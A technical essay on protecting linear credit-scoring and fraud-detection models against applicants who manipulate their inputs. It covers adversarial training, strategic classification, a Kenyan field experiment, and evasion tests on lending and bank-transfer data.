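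The penalty on the largest weight withstood attacks best on both datasets, as the theorem predicts for attackers who want to change few features. The octagonal penalty gave reasonable security with far more zero weights. The researchers conclude that a standard support vector machine can do much worse than one whose penalty matches the attack, which is a concern because security systems often use the standard version.

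They have weaker evidence for matching the penalty to attacks that spread changes across many features. They altered an image of a handwritten 9 until classifiers labeled it an 8. When the attacker had a Euclidean budget, the standard machine and the elastic net resisted better than the two penalties that had done well against sparse attacks. But they tried this on only one image, and they didn't test a budget that lets every feature move by a fixed amount.

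Most of the same group later built an evenly weighted detector of malicious Android apps, described in *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2017). They started from Drebin, a linear detector that checks an app for permissions, web addresses and other features. They kept the 10,000 most informative of more than a million features and trained on 30,000 apps. They set an upper and a lower limit on every weight instead of adding a penalty. These limits have essentially the same effect as penalising the largest weight.

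They then let an attacker who knew the weights change the most useful features first. With the false positive rate held at 1%, the standard detector's detection rate fell to 60% after two changes, and the new detector's fell to 60% after fifteen. The researchers describe this as an improvement of about ten times, but these figures give 7.5. The largest weight averaged 2.5 in the standard detector and 0.5 in the new one. The new detector was only slightly worse at detecting unaltered malware.

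A short scorecard can't gain this much. With twelve features, even equal weights give each feature a twelfth of the total, so an applicant who can forge two documents controls a sixth. Changing the weights could also only help the Android detector up to a point, because after enough changes the malicious apps had almost the same features as harmless ones, and no classifier using those features could separate them well.

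### What adversarial training does to the weights

Linear regression gives the clearest picture of how adversarial training differs from an ordinary penalty. If a case has a prediction error of r, the worst change raises its size to |r| + L, and the squared error becomes

(|r| + L)² = r² + 2L|r| + L².

Averaged over all cases, this is the ordinary squared error plus a penalty that grows with both the leverage and the average size of the errors. The penalty therefore gets stronger automatically when outcomes are noisier. The lasso's penalty doesn't, so its strength has to be chosen to suit the noise. In *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, Ribeiro and colleagues proved an error bound for adversarial training with a budget that can be set without estimating the noise.

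They also compared the weights directly, using data on 442 diabetes patients with ten features. As the budget grew, training against changes to every feature produced almost the same sequence of weights as increasing the lasso penalty, including the zeros. Training against a Euclidean budget gave weights close to those from ridge regression, except that they reached exactly zero at a finite budget, which never happens with ridge. They proved that the solutions match under conditions such as centred features, positive outcomes and weights that aren't too large. For features distributed symmetrically around zero, the match is approximate.

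Sabelli (2026), in *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, reaches a similar result for the training process. With a Euclidean budget and normally distributed features, a squared-error fit that updates the weights one case at a time behaves like an ordinary fit with a ridge penalty that changes during training. If the weights converge, they converge to the solution of a ridge regression. However, no constant step size guarantees that every update brings the weights closer to the best ones, so developers using this method should expect to tune the step size.

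When there are more features than cases, however, every budget below a certain threshold gives the same weights, as Ribeiro and colleagues proved. Of all the weights that fit the training data perfectly, these have the smallest dual norm. Above the threshold, the weights no longer fit the data perfectly, and the change can be abrupt. A developer who tries only budgets below the threshold might wrongly conclude that adversarial training has no effect.

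The same four researchers made the method faster and tested it under attack in a follow-up, *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training* (Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues, 2024). They trained linear regressions on seven public datasets and then let an adversary move every feature by 0.2. The table shows R², the share of the variation in the outcome that the model explains. It is negative when the model does worse than predicting the average every time.

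| Dataset | Adversarial training | Lasso |
|---|---|---|
| Abalone | 0.18 | −0.37 |
| Diabetes | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Diamonds | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| House sales | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| Pollution | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| US crime | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| Wine | 0.14 | 0.02 |

Adversarial training did better on all seven, but the comparison is a little unfair to the lasso. The researchers chose the strength of the lasso's penalty by cross-validation, which normally means testing each setting on unaltered held-out cases. A lasso tuned on altered cases might have come close, because the two methods produce such similar weights.

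The adversarial models used a default training budget calculated from the features alone. It is large enough that, if the outcomes were purely random, the fitted weights would all be zero 95% of the time. This is a sensible way to avoid fitting noise, but the budget does not depend on what an adversary can change, and it shrinks as the data grow. It is about 0.01 for a lender with 12 independent standardised features and 150,000 borrowers, and about 0.2 for one with 250 features and 500 loans. The larger lender's applicants can presumably exaggerate as much as the smaller lender's, so neither should use the default as its security budget.

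### How the fit can go wrong

A model trained with a penalty matched to the wrong budget can be less protected than it seems. Moving each of n features by e gives a change with a Euclidean length of e√n. Training against a length of 0.5 therefore protects 100 features only against changes of 0.05 each, and 1,000 features only against changes of about 0.016 each. For mismatched penalties, Ribeiro and colleagues' bound on the extra error under attack also grows with the square root of the number of features.

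Goodfellow and colleagues warn that adversarial training makes a model that already fits the data poorly fit even worse. If the budget is too large, the fit may set all the weights to zero, which gives every applicant the same score. For logistic regression with a constant and a budget of e per feature, this happens once e reaches half the largest gap between good borrowers and defaulters on any feature, whatever the default rate. In the earlier example, where defaulters were 0.3 standard deviations worse on every feature, an e of 0.15 is enough. If only the defaulters' cases include L, the limit doubles to 0.3, because good borrowers no longer move towards the defaulters.

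If the weights are all zero, the features can't support a useful linear score against that adversary, at least as measured by the loss. Weakening the penalty would only hide this problem. The lender needs better verification or features that are harder to change.

Unequal scales cause errors that are easier to miss. Suppose income is in euros and card utilisation is a share between 0 and 1. An e of 0.2 then lets an applicant overstate income by 20 cents but change utilisation by 20 percentage points. The fit would rely heavily on income, as if it were almost impossible to manipulate. An ordinary penalty has the same flaw, because a weight per euro is tiny and adds little to the penalty.

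Standardising the features helps, but as Xu and colleagues point out, it assumes larger disturbances in features that vary more. That can be badly wrong for skewed features. If most payments are around 50 euros but a few huge ones push the standard deviation to 1,000, an e of 0.1 allows a change of 100 euros, twice the usual payment. Switching on a yes-or-no feature that is present in 1% of cases is a change of ten standard deviations, so an e of 0.2 would rule it out even if the applicant could do it with one click. The remedy is to give each feature its own limit eᵢ from the feature table and use L = Σ eᵢ|wᵢ| in the loss.

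### Choosing the strength on validation data

The stated budget should come from the feature table, but the best budget to train with may be different. Ribeiro and colleagues found that the training budget that worked best under attack didn't always match the attack's budget. A developer should therefore fit several versions of the score, for example with no budget, half the stated budget, the full budget and one and a half times the stated budget, and compare them on newer cases not used for fitting.

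The developer sets each version's threshold so that all versions refuse the same share of good borrowers, using their unaltered data. Otherwise a version could look more secure just because it refuses more people. The developer then counts the defaulters each version refuses, first with their real data and then after the worst feasible change to each one's data. Since the score is linear, the second count only requires adding each defaulter's leverage to their score.

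The two results then have to be combined. For the Android detector, Demontis and colleagues maximised

A + λS,

where A is the detection rate without an attack and S is the average detection rate as the attacker changes from one feature up to some maximum. Averaging over several budgets is useful when nobody knows exactly how much an adversary can do. They set λ to 0.01 to avoid losing more ordinary detection than necessary. This gives the same ranking as assuming that about 1% of attackers adapt to the detector, since maximising A + λS is equivalent to maximising (1 − q)A + qS with q = λ/(1 + λ).

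A lender can choose q directly as the share of defaulters who manipulate their applications. Here is an invented example with three fits:

| Training budget | Defaulters refused, unaltered | Defaulters refused, altered | Overall, q = 1% | Overall, q = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 30% | 69.6% | 58.0% |
| Half the stated budget | 67% | 50% | 66.8% | 61.9% |
| Full stated budget | 58% | 52% | 57.9% | 56.2% |

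If 1% manipulate, ordinary training is best. Training with half the budget becomes better once q exceeds 13%, and training with the full budget is best only when q is above about 82%. With 500 defaulters in the validation data, a rate near 60% has a standard error of about two percentage points, so small differences between versions may be due to chance. If two versions perform about equally well, the one trained with the smaller budget is usually more accurate on honest applicants.

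Adversarial training shrinks the weights, so the resulting scores are usually too close to the average to serve as log-odds. The developer can correct this by multiplying every score by the same number and adding a constant, both fitted to unaltered cases. This leaves relative leverage unchanged.

The developer should also check the chosen version against a budget it wasn't trained for, since a fit that lowers relative leverage under one budget can raise it under another. If a dense and a sparse budget are both plausible, the developer can simulate both on the validation cases and replace S with the lower of each version's two refusal rates.

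## Weighting features by what they cost to manipulate

So far, we have assumed a budget that limits how far the adversary can move each feature, regardless of the feature's weight, but people put more effort into changes that help them more. If a lender halves the weight on stated savings, applicants gain less from each exaggeration and so have less reason to exaggerate. This is the main argument for giving a manipulable feature less weight instead of dropping it.

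### How far people move a feature

Suppose a person gains b for each unit the score rises, for example through a higher credit limit, and pays cd²/2 to move a feature by d. The number c measures how hard the feature is to move, and the square makes each further step cost more than the one before. If the feature has weight w, a move of d leaves the person with a net gain of

bwd − cd²/2.

This is largest when a slightly bigger move would add as much cost (cd) as benefit (bw). The person therefore moves the feature by d = bw/c, which raises the score by bw²/c. Adding up the features gives a total shift of

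b × Σ wᵢ²/cᵢ.

With c = 1, a weight of 1 on a single feature lets manipulation shift the score by b. If that weight is split evenly over ten features, each also with c = 1, the total shift is 10 × 0.01b = 0.1b, because no single feature is worth much effort to manipulate. Halving a feature's weight cuts its contribution to a quarter, whereas with a fixed budget for each feature, the contribution would only fall by half.

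The tenfold gain requires ten features that carry the same information but take separate effort to change, such as ten independent records of one income. If the features are uncorrelated, weights of 0.1 also shrink the standard deviation of the score from 1 to 0.32. Restoring it to 1 requires weights of 0.32, which bring the shift back to b. The gain also disappears if a single action moves all ten copies by b, because their weights add up to 1 and the score again shifts by b.

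When the decision is yes or no, an applicant gains nothing from a higher score unless it is high enough to pass. If K = Σ wᵢ²/cᵢ, raising the score by m costs at least m²/(2K), so an applicant who values the loan at V will close any gap to the passing score up to √(2VK). Reducing K from 1 to 0.1 reduces this maximum gap by about two thirds.

Quadratic costs describe forgery poorly because a fake payslip costs about the same whatever income it shows. A lower weight on income therefore wouldn't make the forger claim less. The fixed-budget formulas suit this case better.

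### Less weight or none

Manipulation does damage because some people exaggerate much more than others. If everyone responded to the weights in the same way, all scores would rise by the same amount, and the lender could offset this by lowering the constant.

Suppose a lender uses one feature to predict a standardised measure of ability to repay, and the feature equals that measure when nobody manipulates it. If the feature has weight w, each person raises it by wg, where g varies between people with a standard deviation of 1 and is unrelated to ability to repay. After the model's constant is adjusted for the average shift, the mean squared error is (1 − w)² + w⁴. The first term comes from unused information in the feature, and the second from differences in how much people manipulate it.

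| Weight | Unused information | Manipulation | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (feature dropped) | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.59 (lowest error) | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| 0.68 (repeated refitting) | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| 1 (ordinary fit) | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In this example, dropping the feature is as bad as ignoring manipulation. Even if g had a standard deviation of 10, the best weight would be 0.16, because a small weight gives people very little reason to manipulate the feature. Dropping the feature makes more sense when its weight can be moved to a verified one.

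*Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) argues that relying more heavily on data makes people manipulate them more, which makes the data less informative. The row for repeated refitting illustrates this argument. A lender that refits on manipulated data in this example chooses a new weight of 1/(1 + w²), where w is the current weight. Starting from 1, the weight goes to 0.5, 0.8, 0.61 and 0.73, and eventually settles at 0.68. A small cut from there hardly worsens the fit to the existing data but reduces manipulation, so the best weight is below 0.68.

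Keeping the weight at 0.59 is difficult because the best fit to the latest data would then be 0.74. A lender that keeps refitting ends up back at 0.68, so it has to commit to a weight below the one that best fits the data. In slides on the same work, Frankel and Kartik give credit scores as an example where competition prevents this commitment, because the market settles on whatever fits the data at the time. They suggest that government policy or collusion could make it possible.

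Computer scientists study the same problem under the name strategic classification. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes a game in which a "Jury" publishes a classifier and a "Contestant" then decides whether changing an input is worth the cost. The Jury wants to classify the original input correctly, so it has to anticipate the Contestant's response. Finding the best classifier is NP-hard in general. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) adds that even a local optimum cannot be found in polynomial time unless the complexity classes P and PLS are equal. Hardt and colleagues found efficient, nearly optimal methods for "separable" costs, where the cost of a change is the difference between a value for the new input and a value for the old one.

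### A field experiment in Kenya

*Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) reports the most direct test with real people. The figures below are from a later version, *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2025), and its online appendix (2026). The economists built a smartphone app that imitates digital lenders, which score borrowers on how they use their phones. Such lenders already face manipulation. In one case the economists cite, a fraudster used 30 SIM cards to work out a lender's rules and then took $30,000 in a day.

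The experiment had 1,557 participants recruited in Nairobi, and the app recorded more than 1,000 measures of phone use. Because financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, they instead paid participants up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) a week, based on a linear rule's predictions of characteristics such as income or intelligence test results.

The experiment measured manipulation costs by paying people a flat amount in some weeks and a random rate for one behaviour in others, such as 12 shillings for every incoming call. Under quadratic costs, a rate of w changes the behaviour by w/c, where c is the cost of manipulating it, so the size of the change gives c. Texts sent had a cost of 0.035 (in cents per text squared), so paying one cent per text adds about 29 texts a week. Outgoing calls had a cost of 0.48, so paying one cent per call adds about two calls a week. Incoming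 calls were harder to change than outgoing ones, and complex measures, such as how much texting varied from day to day, were harder to change than simple counts. People at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found manipulation twice as easy as people at the 10th.

The researchers then chose the weights that minimised squared error after each person's predicted response, allowing for differences in gaming ability. For comparison, they fitted an ordinary lasso. Both rules used at most three features, partly so that participants could read them on a small screen. For income, the weights in cents per action were:

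| Behaviour | Manipulation cost | Ordinary rule | Cost-adjusted rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 0.035 | −0.395 | −0.107 |
| Texts received | 0.037 | 0.065 | 0 |
| Evening texts, sent or received | 0.057 | 0 | −0.121 |
| Calls made | 0.480 | 0.625 | 0.542 |

The adjustment cut the weight on texts sent by 73% and the weight on calls by only 13%. With these numbers, the formula Σ wᵢ²/cᵢ predicts that a person of typical gaming ability gains 5.4 cents from the ordinary rule and 1.2 cents from the adjusted one. Both gains are far smaller than the rules' typical error of about $3.60, so most of the damage the model predicted presumably came from a few people who could game the rule far more easily than the rest.

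Finally, the researchers paid people according to these rules, telling some participants the exact weights and others only what the app was predicting. The table shows the typical error (root mean squared error) in dollars, averaged over all predicted characteristics.

| Setting | Ordinary rule | Cost-adjusted rule |
|---|---|---|
| No reward for manipulation | 3.66 | 3.74 |
| Reward, weights hidden | 3.78 | 3.71 |
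| Reward, weights disclosed | 4.64 | 4.13 |

When the weights were disclosed, the adjusted rule's error was 11% lower than the ordinary rule's, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.021). For income alone, it was 5% lower, which could easily be chance. When the weights were hidden, the two rules did about equally well. Disclosing the weights raised the ordinary rule's error by 23%, but switching to the adjusted rule at the same time limited the increase to 9.3%.

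Keeping the weights secret mattered because people guessed them badly. When people knew the weights, 75% of the estimated changes in behaviour went in the direction the rule rewarded, compared with 39% when they didn't.

The researchers preferred characteristics for which the two rules differed clearly, which probably makes the gain look larger than it would for randomly chosen ones. Phone use also predicted these characteristics weakly, explaining less than 3% of the variation in income. The cost estimates used in the experiment contained errors, although the median rule still achieved 90% of the improvement expected with corrected estimates. Participants competed for small prizes, so the results may not carry over to people who badly need a loan.

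The appendix also compares underweighting with dropping, but only in simulations. For income, the predicted error with disclosed weights was $3.88 for the ordinary rule, $3.60 for a lasso restricted to the half of the features that were hardest to manipulate, and $3.59 for the cost-adjusted rule, so dropping features achieved nearly all of the gain. For intelligence, dropping features gave a slightly higher error than the ordinary rule ($4.991 against $4.988), while the adjusted rule did slightly better ($4.975). The adjusted rule's advantage over dropping features looks small, even though the simulation favours it by assuming that people respond exactly as the cost model predicts.

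The fitted rules also leave out links between behaviours. For example, paying people for missed incoming calls made them send more texts, perhaps to ask friends to call. Most of these effects were estimated too imprecisely to use, so the researchers set them all to zero. A lender whose features share raw inputs should apply the costs to the pulled-back weights instead.

### Estimating costs without an experiment

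Few lenders could pay applicants to manipulate their features. Björkegren and colleagues tried a cheaper method, asking 13 experts and 158 online workers to predict how Kenyans would respond to each payment. The answers had a correlation of only 0.30 with the costs measured in the experiment. Respondents greatly underestimated how much costs differ across seven behaviours, with the highest about 1.5 times the lowest in the survey but about 100 times the lowest in the experiment. Even so, in simulations, a rule based on the survey achieved about 80% of the improvement that the experimental costs gave for income, though none of it for intelligence.

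Prices are another source of cost estimates. A lender can look up the price of a balance transfer, and a phone company's tariff lists the price of extra calls. These amounts can go directly into the cost column of the feature table. To get c from a price, the lender also needs the size of the change in the feature. If moving a feature by 0.5 standard deviations costs 50 euros, then c × 0.5²/2 = 50 and c is 400.

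A lender that mainly wants security doesn't need exact cost estimates. Kireev and colleagues note that a lower bound on the adversary's costs is enough, because a system that withstands an adversary with those costs also withstands one with higher costs. But underestimating costs makes the model less accurate. If the true costs are twice the estimates, the model is fitted to withstand twice as much manipulation as will happen, so it underweights useful features.

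A larger payment justifies more spending on disguise, so b in the response model should be larger for it. In Kireev and colleagues' experiments, defences that treated every case as equally valuable could weaken protection against fraudsters who weigh costs against gains. Defences designed for such fraudsters worked well against them and against adversaries with a fixed spending limit.

If the lender's estimates are wrong, features will move more or less than predicted after launch. Suppose b is 1, a feature has a weight of 0.5, and the lender estimates that c is 2.5. The feature should then move by 0.2 standard deviations on average. If it moves by 0.4 in the direction that improves applicants' scores and repayment doesn't improve, c is probably closer to 1.25 and the weight is too high. If it barely moves, the lender may be giving up accuracy unnecessarily. A recession or a new marketing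 campaign could also shift the average, so it helps to compare the feature with similar ones that have no weight in the score.

In Kenya, the model overestimated the average error of the ordinary rules with disclosed weights, predicting $7.78 when the actual figure was $4.64. Its prediction for the adjusted rules, $4.02, was close to the actual $4.13. Björkegren and colleagues conclude that precise costs may not be essential as long as the fit avoids the weights most exposed to manipulation. That is reassuring for a lender that can correct its score later. *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs* (2024) studies the harder case, in which the decision maker doesn't know the costs and has to commit to one rule.

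### Gaming and real improvement

Some of the feature changes that a cost-based fit is meant to prevent are worth having, such as when a borrower pays down a card balance instead of moving it to a lender that doesn't report it. Björkegren and colleagues do not model changes that affect the outcome itself, so their method would treat repayment as manipulation.

Suppose utilisation has a weight of −0.4, b and c are both 1, and each standard deviation of real repayment raises the true log-odds by 0.3. An applicant lowers utilisation by 0.4 standard deviations and raises the score by 0.16. Of that gain, 0.12 is real if the applicant repaid debt, and none is real if the applicant moved the balance elsewhere. Halving the weight cuts the gain from moving the balance from 0.16 to 0.04, but it also cuts the real improvement from repaying from 0.12 to 0.06. Combining the debts into one total, the remedy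 for substitutes described earlier, avoids this trade-off.

Manipulation can help a lender tell borrowers apart if reliable borrowers can raise a feature more easily than unreliable ones. In one of Björkegren and colleagues' artificial examples, the people the decision maker wanted to select were better at manipulation. The ordinary rule's squared error fell from 24.6 before manipulation to 20.5 after it, and their method reduced it to 10.4. A lender would need evidence of this pattern before relying on it, since professional fraudsters are presumably better at manipulation than most honest applicants.

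### The burden on honest applicants

Protection against gaming can also burden people who would repay. In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018) measure this "social burden" as the average cost that people who deserve acceptance would have to bear to get it. The burden is zero for someone the rule already accepts. The researchers note that even creditworthy Americans routinely open credit lines just to improve their scores.

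In Milli and colleagues' model, any rule is equivalent to accepting everyone whose features imply a probability of repayment above some threshold. The most accurate threshold is 0.5 without gaming and at least that high with it, because some unreliable applicants raise their apparent probability to get past the threshold. Raising the threshold never makes acceptance easier for anyone. Milli and colleagues prove that whenever the institution becomes more accurate than it would be with a threshold of 0.5, the social burden rises. They also find that the burden can fall more heavily on disadvantaged groups, and that the gap widens as the institution protects itself better against gaming.

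In the quadratic model, this can happen with weights too. Closing a gap of m costs anyone m²/(2K), so reducing K from 1 to 0.1 raises the cost of closing a gap of 0.2 from 0.02 to 0.2. This deters forgers, but it also multiplies by ten the cost to an honest borrower of making up for a missing record or an unlucky month.

The theorem doesn't settle the question for cost-based weights, however, because it assumes that the cost of a change depends only on how much it raises the apparent probability of repayment. This excludes the case these weights are meant for, in which one feature is much cheaper to fake than another that looks equally good to the lender. Moving weight between two such features could make the score more accurate without raising the average burden, depending on which honest borrowers fall short.

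Gaming is also a burden on applicants. When a higher score brings a higher credit limit or a lower price, everyone has a reason to manipulate, and in the quadratic model each person spends b²K/2 on it. Reducing K lowers that expense for honest applicants. With the income rules in Kenya, a person of typical gaming ability spends 0.6 cents instead of 2.7. Cost-based weights also make publishing the score less risky, and a published score lets applicants see what counts without guessing or paying for advice.

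Milli and colleagues recommend choosing a threshold between the one that ignores manipulation and the one that maximises accuracy, depending on the setting. A lender can apply the same idea to weights. For each candidate score, it can take the good borrowers in its validation data who fall below the threshold, calculate how much each would have to spend to pass, and compare the averages between groups before deciding how much protection against manipulation to build in.

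## Testing the score on fraud and credit data

Before using the score, a lender or card issuer can test the choices from the earlier sections on its own past cases. It takes known defaults or confirmed frauds, changes each one as far as the budget allows, and counts how many the score still catches. The test runs offline on copies of the score and the data, so nobody has to submit an altered application to a live system.

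### Running the test

1. Freeze the score. Fix the weights, the constant, the bin edges and the code that calculates the features. Choose recent cases that played no part in the fitting, and set the threshold so that the score refuses a chosen share of the unaltered good cases, such as 10%. This share is the false-alarm rate.

2. Apply the feature table to each bad case. The limits depend on the case's own values.

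3. Compute the worst feasible change for each bad case, recalculate the derived features and score the case again with the real code. The score should move by exactly the predicted amount. If it doesn't, the feature table has probably missed a link between features.

4. Plot the share of bad cases that the score still catches as the budget grows, without moving the threshold.

5. Refit the score for each proposed set of features and repeat the test with the same cases and the same false-alarm rate. Report the accuracy on unaltered cases next to each curve.

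For a linear score with a single budget, the tester can draw the whole curve from one number per case, the smallest budget that gets the case past the threshold. This number is the case's margin divided by the dual norm of the weights. Sorting the bad cases by this number shows how many the score catches at any budget. If the limits differ between cases, the tester has to calculate leverage at several budgets instead.

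Fixing the false-alarm rate can change which score looks better. An earlier example compared a score with 100 independent features to one with 10. On each feature, defaulters were 0.3 standard deviations worse than good borrowers. If each score refuses 10% of good borrowers, it refuses the following shares of defaulters.

| What defaulters can change | 100 features | 10 features |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 96% | 37% |
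| Every feature by 0.1 | 76% | 26% |
| Every feature by 0.2 | 39% | 17% |
| Every feature by 0.3 | 10% | 10% |
| Any five features by one unit | 89% | 3% |

In the earlier comparison, the short score seemed better when every feature could move by 0.2, but it also refused far more good borrowers. At equal false-alarm rates, the long score catches more defaulters until every feature can move by 0.3, which is the full gap between the groups rather than half of it. The half-gap rule is therefore useful only for finding candidates for removal, and the decision to remove them should be based on a comparison at equal false-alarm rates.

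Small differences between two curves can be due to chance. Because the tester runs both scores on the same cases, they can count the cases on which the scores disagree. Suppose that, out of 500 altered defaulters, the first score catches 30 that the second misses, and the second catches 10 that the first misses. The first score's catch rate is then four percentage points higher, with a standard error of about 1.3 points.

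A lender that uses the score to set interest rates should also check calibration, which is how well the predicted default rates match the actual ones. An applicant who later defaults can get too low a rate by manipulating the application, even if the lender would have approved the loan anyway. *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* (Baviskar, 2025) measures how attacks affect calibration as well as the ranking of cases.

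### A credit score on Lending Club data

In September 2026, Niewzwaag and colleagues published a test of this kind on 396,030 loans from the American platform Lending Club. They fitted a logistic regression, which is a linear score, and two nonlinear models, a neural network and a transformer. The attacks could change only features an applicant might control: income, debt-to-income ratio, revolving balance, card utilisation, loan purpose and postcode. The attacks that follow the model's slope changed only the four numeric features, because loan purpose and postcode are one-hot encoded and a small step in a one-hot column would create a fraction of a category.

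Two of these attacks changed each feature by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, one in a single step and the other in many small steps. Their results on the logistic regression were identical because a linear score has the same slope everywhere. A third attack, DeepFool, searches for the smallest change that reaches the threshold, with no fixed limit on its size. The table shows results for the logistic regression, with random corruption of the data for comparison.

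| Change to the test loans | AUC | Defaulters refused | Good borrowers refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.904 | 75.8% | 16.1% |
| Four figures by up to 0.1 | 0.862 | 65.0% | 16.1% |
| DeepFool | 0.870 | 56.2% | 16.1% |
| Random extreme values | 0.861 | 73.7% | 19.4% |

The constrained attack got about 1,300 more defaulters accepted, out of roughly 12,300 in each round of testing. AUC measures this damage poorly. Random corruption lowered AUC as much as the targeted attack did, but mostly because it caused good borrowers to be refused. DeepFool lowered AUC less while getting the most defaulters past the threshold, probably because it stops changing a case once the case crosses.

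DeepFool's result is also not a worst case. It got only about a quarter of the defaulters that the score had caught past the threshold. If any changeable feature has a nonzero weight, an attack on a linear score should succeed with every defaulter when the size of the changes is unlimited. Something other than a size limit must therefore have stopped DeepFool, perhaps the limits of the 0-to-1 scale.

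It is hard to say how large a change of 0.1 is in practice, because Niewzwaag and colleagues removed implausible values before scaling but don't give the cut-off for income. If they kept the highest income in the data, 8.7 million dollars, a change of 0.1 would be about 870,000 dollars, or 14 standard deviations. If they cut incomes off at 250,000 dollars, it would be 25,000 dollars, or 0.4 standard deviations.

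The attack also treated linked features as independent. For example, it could raise income without lowering the debt-to-income ratio, or lower utilisation without changing the balance. It kept the interest rate and loan grade fixed, although the platform presumably sets both partly from the application, so a false income might improve them too.

The tuning runs before the main experiment let the attacks change every feature. At 0.1, the AUC fell to 0.78 with the single-step attack and 0.74 with the repeated one. The paper doesn't name the model in these runs, but it is unlikely to be the logistic regression, because the two attacks would have given the same figure. The neural network, which the paper calls its baseline, is a better guess. Its AUC was about 0.87 under the constrained attacks, so the constraint seems to have prevented most of the damage. The logistic regression's 0.862 is probably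 not comparable with 0.78 or 0.74, because it comes from a different model.

### When the test gives away the answer

Niewzwaag and colleagues also retrained their models on data that included altered loans. For the logistic regression, the results look too good.

| Changes used in training | Defaulters refused, unaltered | Defaulters refused, altered | Good borrowers refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.8% | 65.0% | 16.1% |
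| Single-step attack | 71.0% | 86.8% | 14.0% |
| Repeated attack | 74.5% | 89.9% | 16.5% |

The retrained scores caught more defaulters after the attack than before it. A worst-case test can't give this result, because an adversary can always leave the application unchanged. The attack therefore didn't use the worst changes for the retrained scores, and most likely used changes designed for the original score.

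The attack also altered only the defaulters' loans, which we can tell because the share of good borrowers refused didn't change. If every altered loan is a default and the alterations follow the same pattern, a model can learn to recognise the pattern. This is a form of label leakage, in which the inputs reveal the outcome in a way they wouldn't in real use. Niewzwaag and colleagues give much the same explanation for the high scores. They argue that training against DeepFool makes the model genuinely more resistant, because DeepFool's changes stay close to the threshold. But the logistic regression trained this way also caught slightly more defaulters after those changes (76.8%) than before them (76.5%).

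Suppose the original weight on income is 0.5, and every altered defaulter in the training data overstates income by 0.2. Retraining might change the weight to −0.3, because high reported incomes now go with default. In a test that again overstates income by 0.2, a defaulter's score would then fall by 0.06. But an adversary who knew the new weights would understate income by 0.2 and gain 0.06. Retraining would have reduced the adversary's gain from 0.10 to 0.06, which is useful but a much smaller improvement than the test result implies.

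The remedy is to recompute the worst change each time the score is refitted. The worst-case loss in the section on fitting weights does this automatically during training, because its leverage depends on the current weights. Altering some good borrowers' applications is also worthwhile, since people who repay sometimes exaggerate too.

The high AUC on unaltered Lending Club loans may be misleading, because some postcodes in this extract of the data may reveal who defaulted. The three models scored between 0.903 and 0.906 on these loans, but only 0.70 to 0.71 when Niewzwaag and colleagues repeated the study on loans from another platform, Prosper, using states instead of postcodes. The postcode explanation is only a suspicion, and the Prosper data were also much smaller, with about 3,900 loans in each round of testing compared with 62,600.

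A tester can check for leakage by calculating the default rate for each postcode and refitting the model without postcodes. Default rates close to 0% or 100% in large postcodes, or a sharp fall in AUC after the refit, would be clear signs of it. If there is leakage, the attack results probably understate the danger to a real lender, because the postcode would put many defaulters so far below the threshold that no plausible change to income or utilisation could get them past it. A false postcode might get them past it, but the attacks that follow the slope couldn't change postcodes.

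On Prosper, the constrained attack lowered the logistic regression's AUC from 0.702 to 0.666, a drop similar to the one on Lending Club. The neural network's AUC fell much further, from 0.698 to 0.588. After the network was trained on the single-step attack, its AUC was 0.811 on altered loans and 0.705 on unaltered ones, so the problem with the retrained models appeared on Prosper too.

### Fraud detectors under attack

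Fraud tests must account for features that combine many transactions. In *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems*, Carminati, Santini and colleagues (2020) used about a million online bank transfers from two periods. Most of the detectors used features such as the number and average value of a customer's transfers in the past 7 or 30 days. The simulated fraudster could choose only the amount and time of a transfer, and the researchers then recalculated the features, much as Melo and colleagues did for card payments.

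The data contained no known frauds, so the researchers added artificial ones, which made up about 1% of transactions. They tested six detectors, each of which flagged the riskiest 1% of transfers. In most runs, the fraudster had a substitute model and submitted only the transfers that this model classified as safe. In the runs with full knowledge, the substitute was an exact copy of the detector, so every submitted transfer passed. For those runs, the share of planned transfers that the copy did not flag is more useful than the pass rate.

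| | Logistic regression (linear) | Random forest (not linear) |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds caught in validation, no attack | 46% | 96% |
| Submitted transfers that passed, partial or no knowledge | 98–100% | 52–65% |
| Planned transfers that passed, full knowledge | 97–99.5% | 31–39% |

A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, did much better than the logistic regression. However, the logistic regression was already missing more than half of the frauds before any attack. The results show that this detector was weak but don't show how much of the weakness came from its being linear. A comparison would need both models to start from a similar detection rate, or at least a count of how many of the same frauds each model missed without the attack.

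*Security and robustness of automated credit decision algorithms*, apparently a student project, ranks the models in the opposite order, finding logistic regression less accurate than gradient-boosted trees on credit decisions but much harder to manipulate. The results may differ partly because this project counts how often an attack changes a decision. A poor detector can do well on that measure, since an attacker doesn't need to alter a fraud that it already misses. Reporting the share of all bad cases caught before and after the changes avoids this problem.

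Carminati and colleagues' results also show why a fraud test should count whole series of payments. When the fraudster knew nothing about the detector and aimed to make 20 transfers of 2,500 euros from each account, the random forest let 63% of the submitted transfers through. But it detected 93% of the series, so a bank that blocks the account after the first alert would lose much less than you would expect from the 63%. The logistic regression detected none of the series.

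The Chinese shopping platform Taobao faces a different kind of fraud, in which sellers pay for fake purchases to make their products look popular. In *Securing the Deep Fraud Detector in Large-Scale E-Commerce Platform*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2019) attacked the deep neural network that Taobao was using to detect this fraud. They trained it on three million transactions and tested it on 300,000 later ones, of which about one in 31 was fraudulent. Its features included how many times a buyer had interacted with products in each category during the past month. The attack could only add to these counts, in whole numbers.

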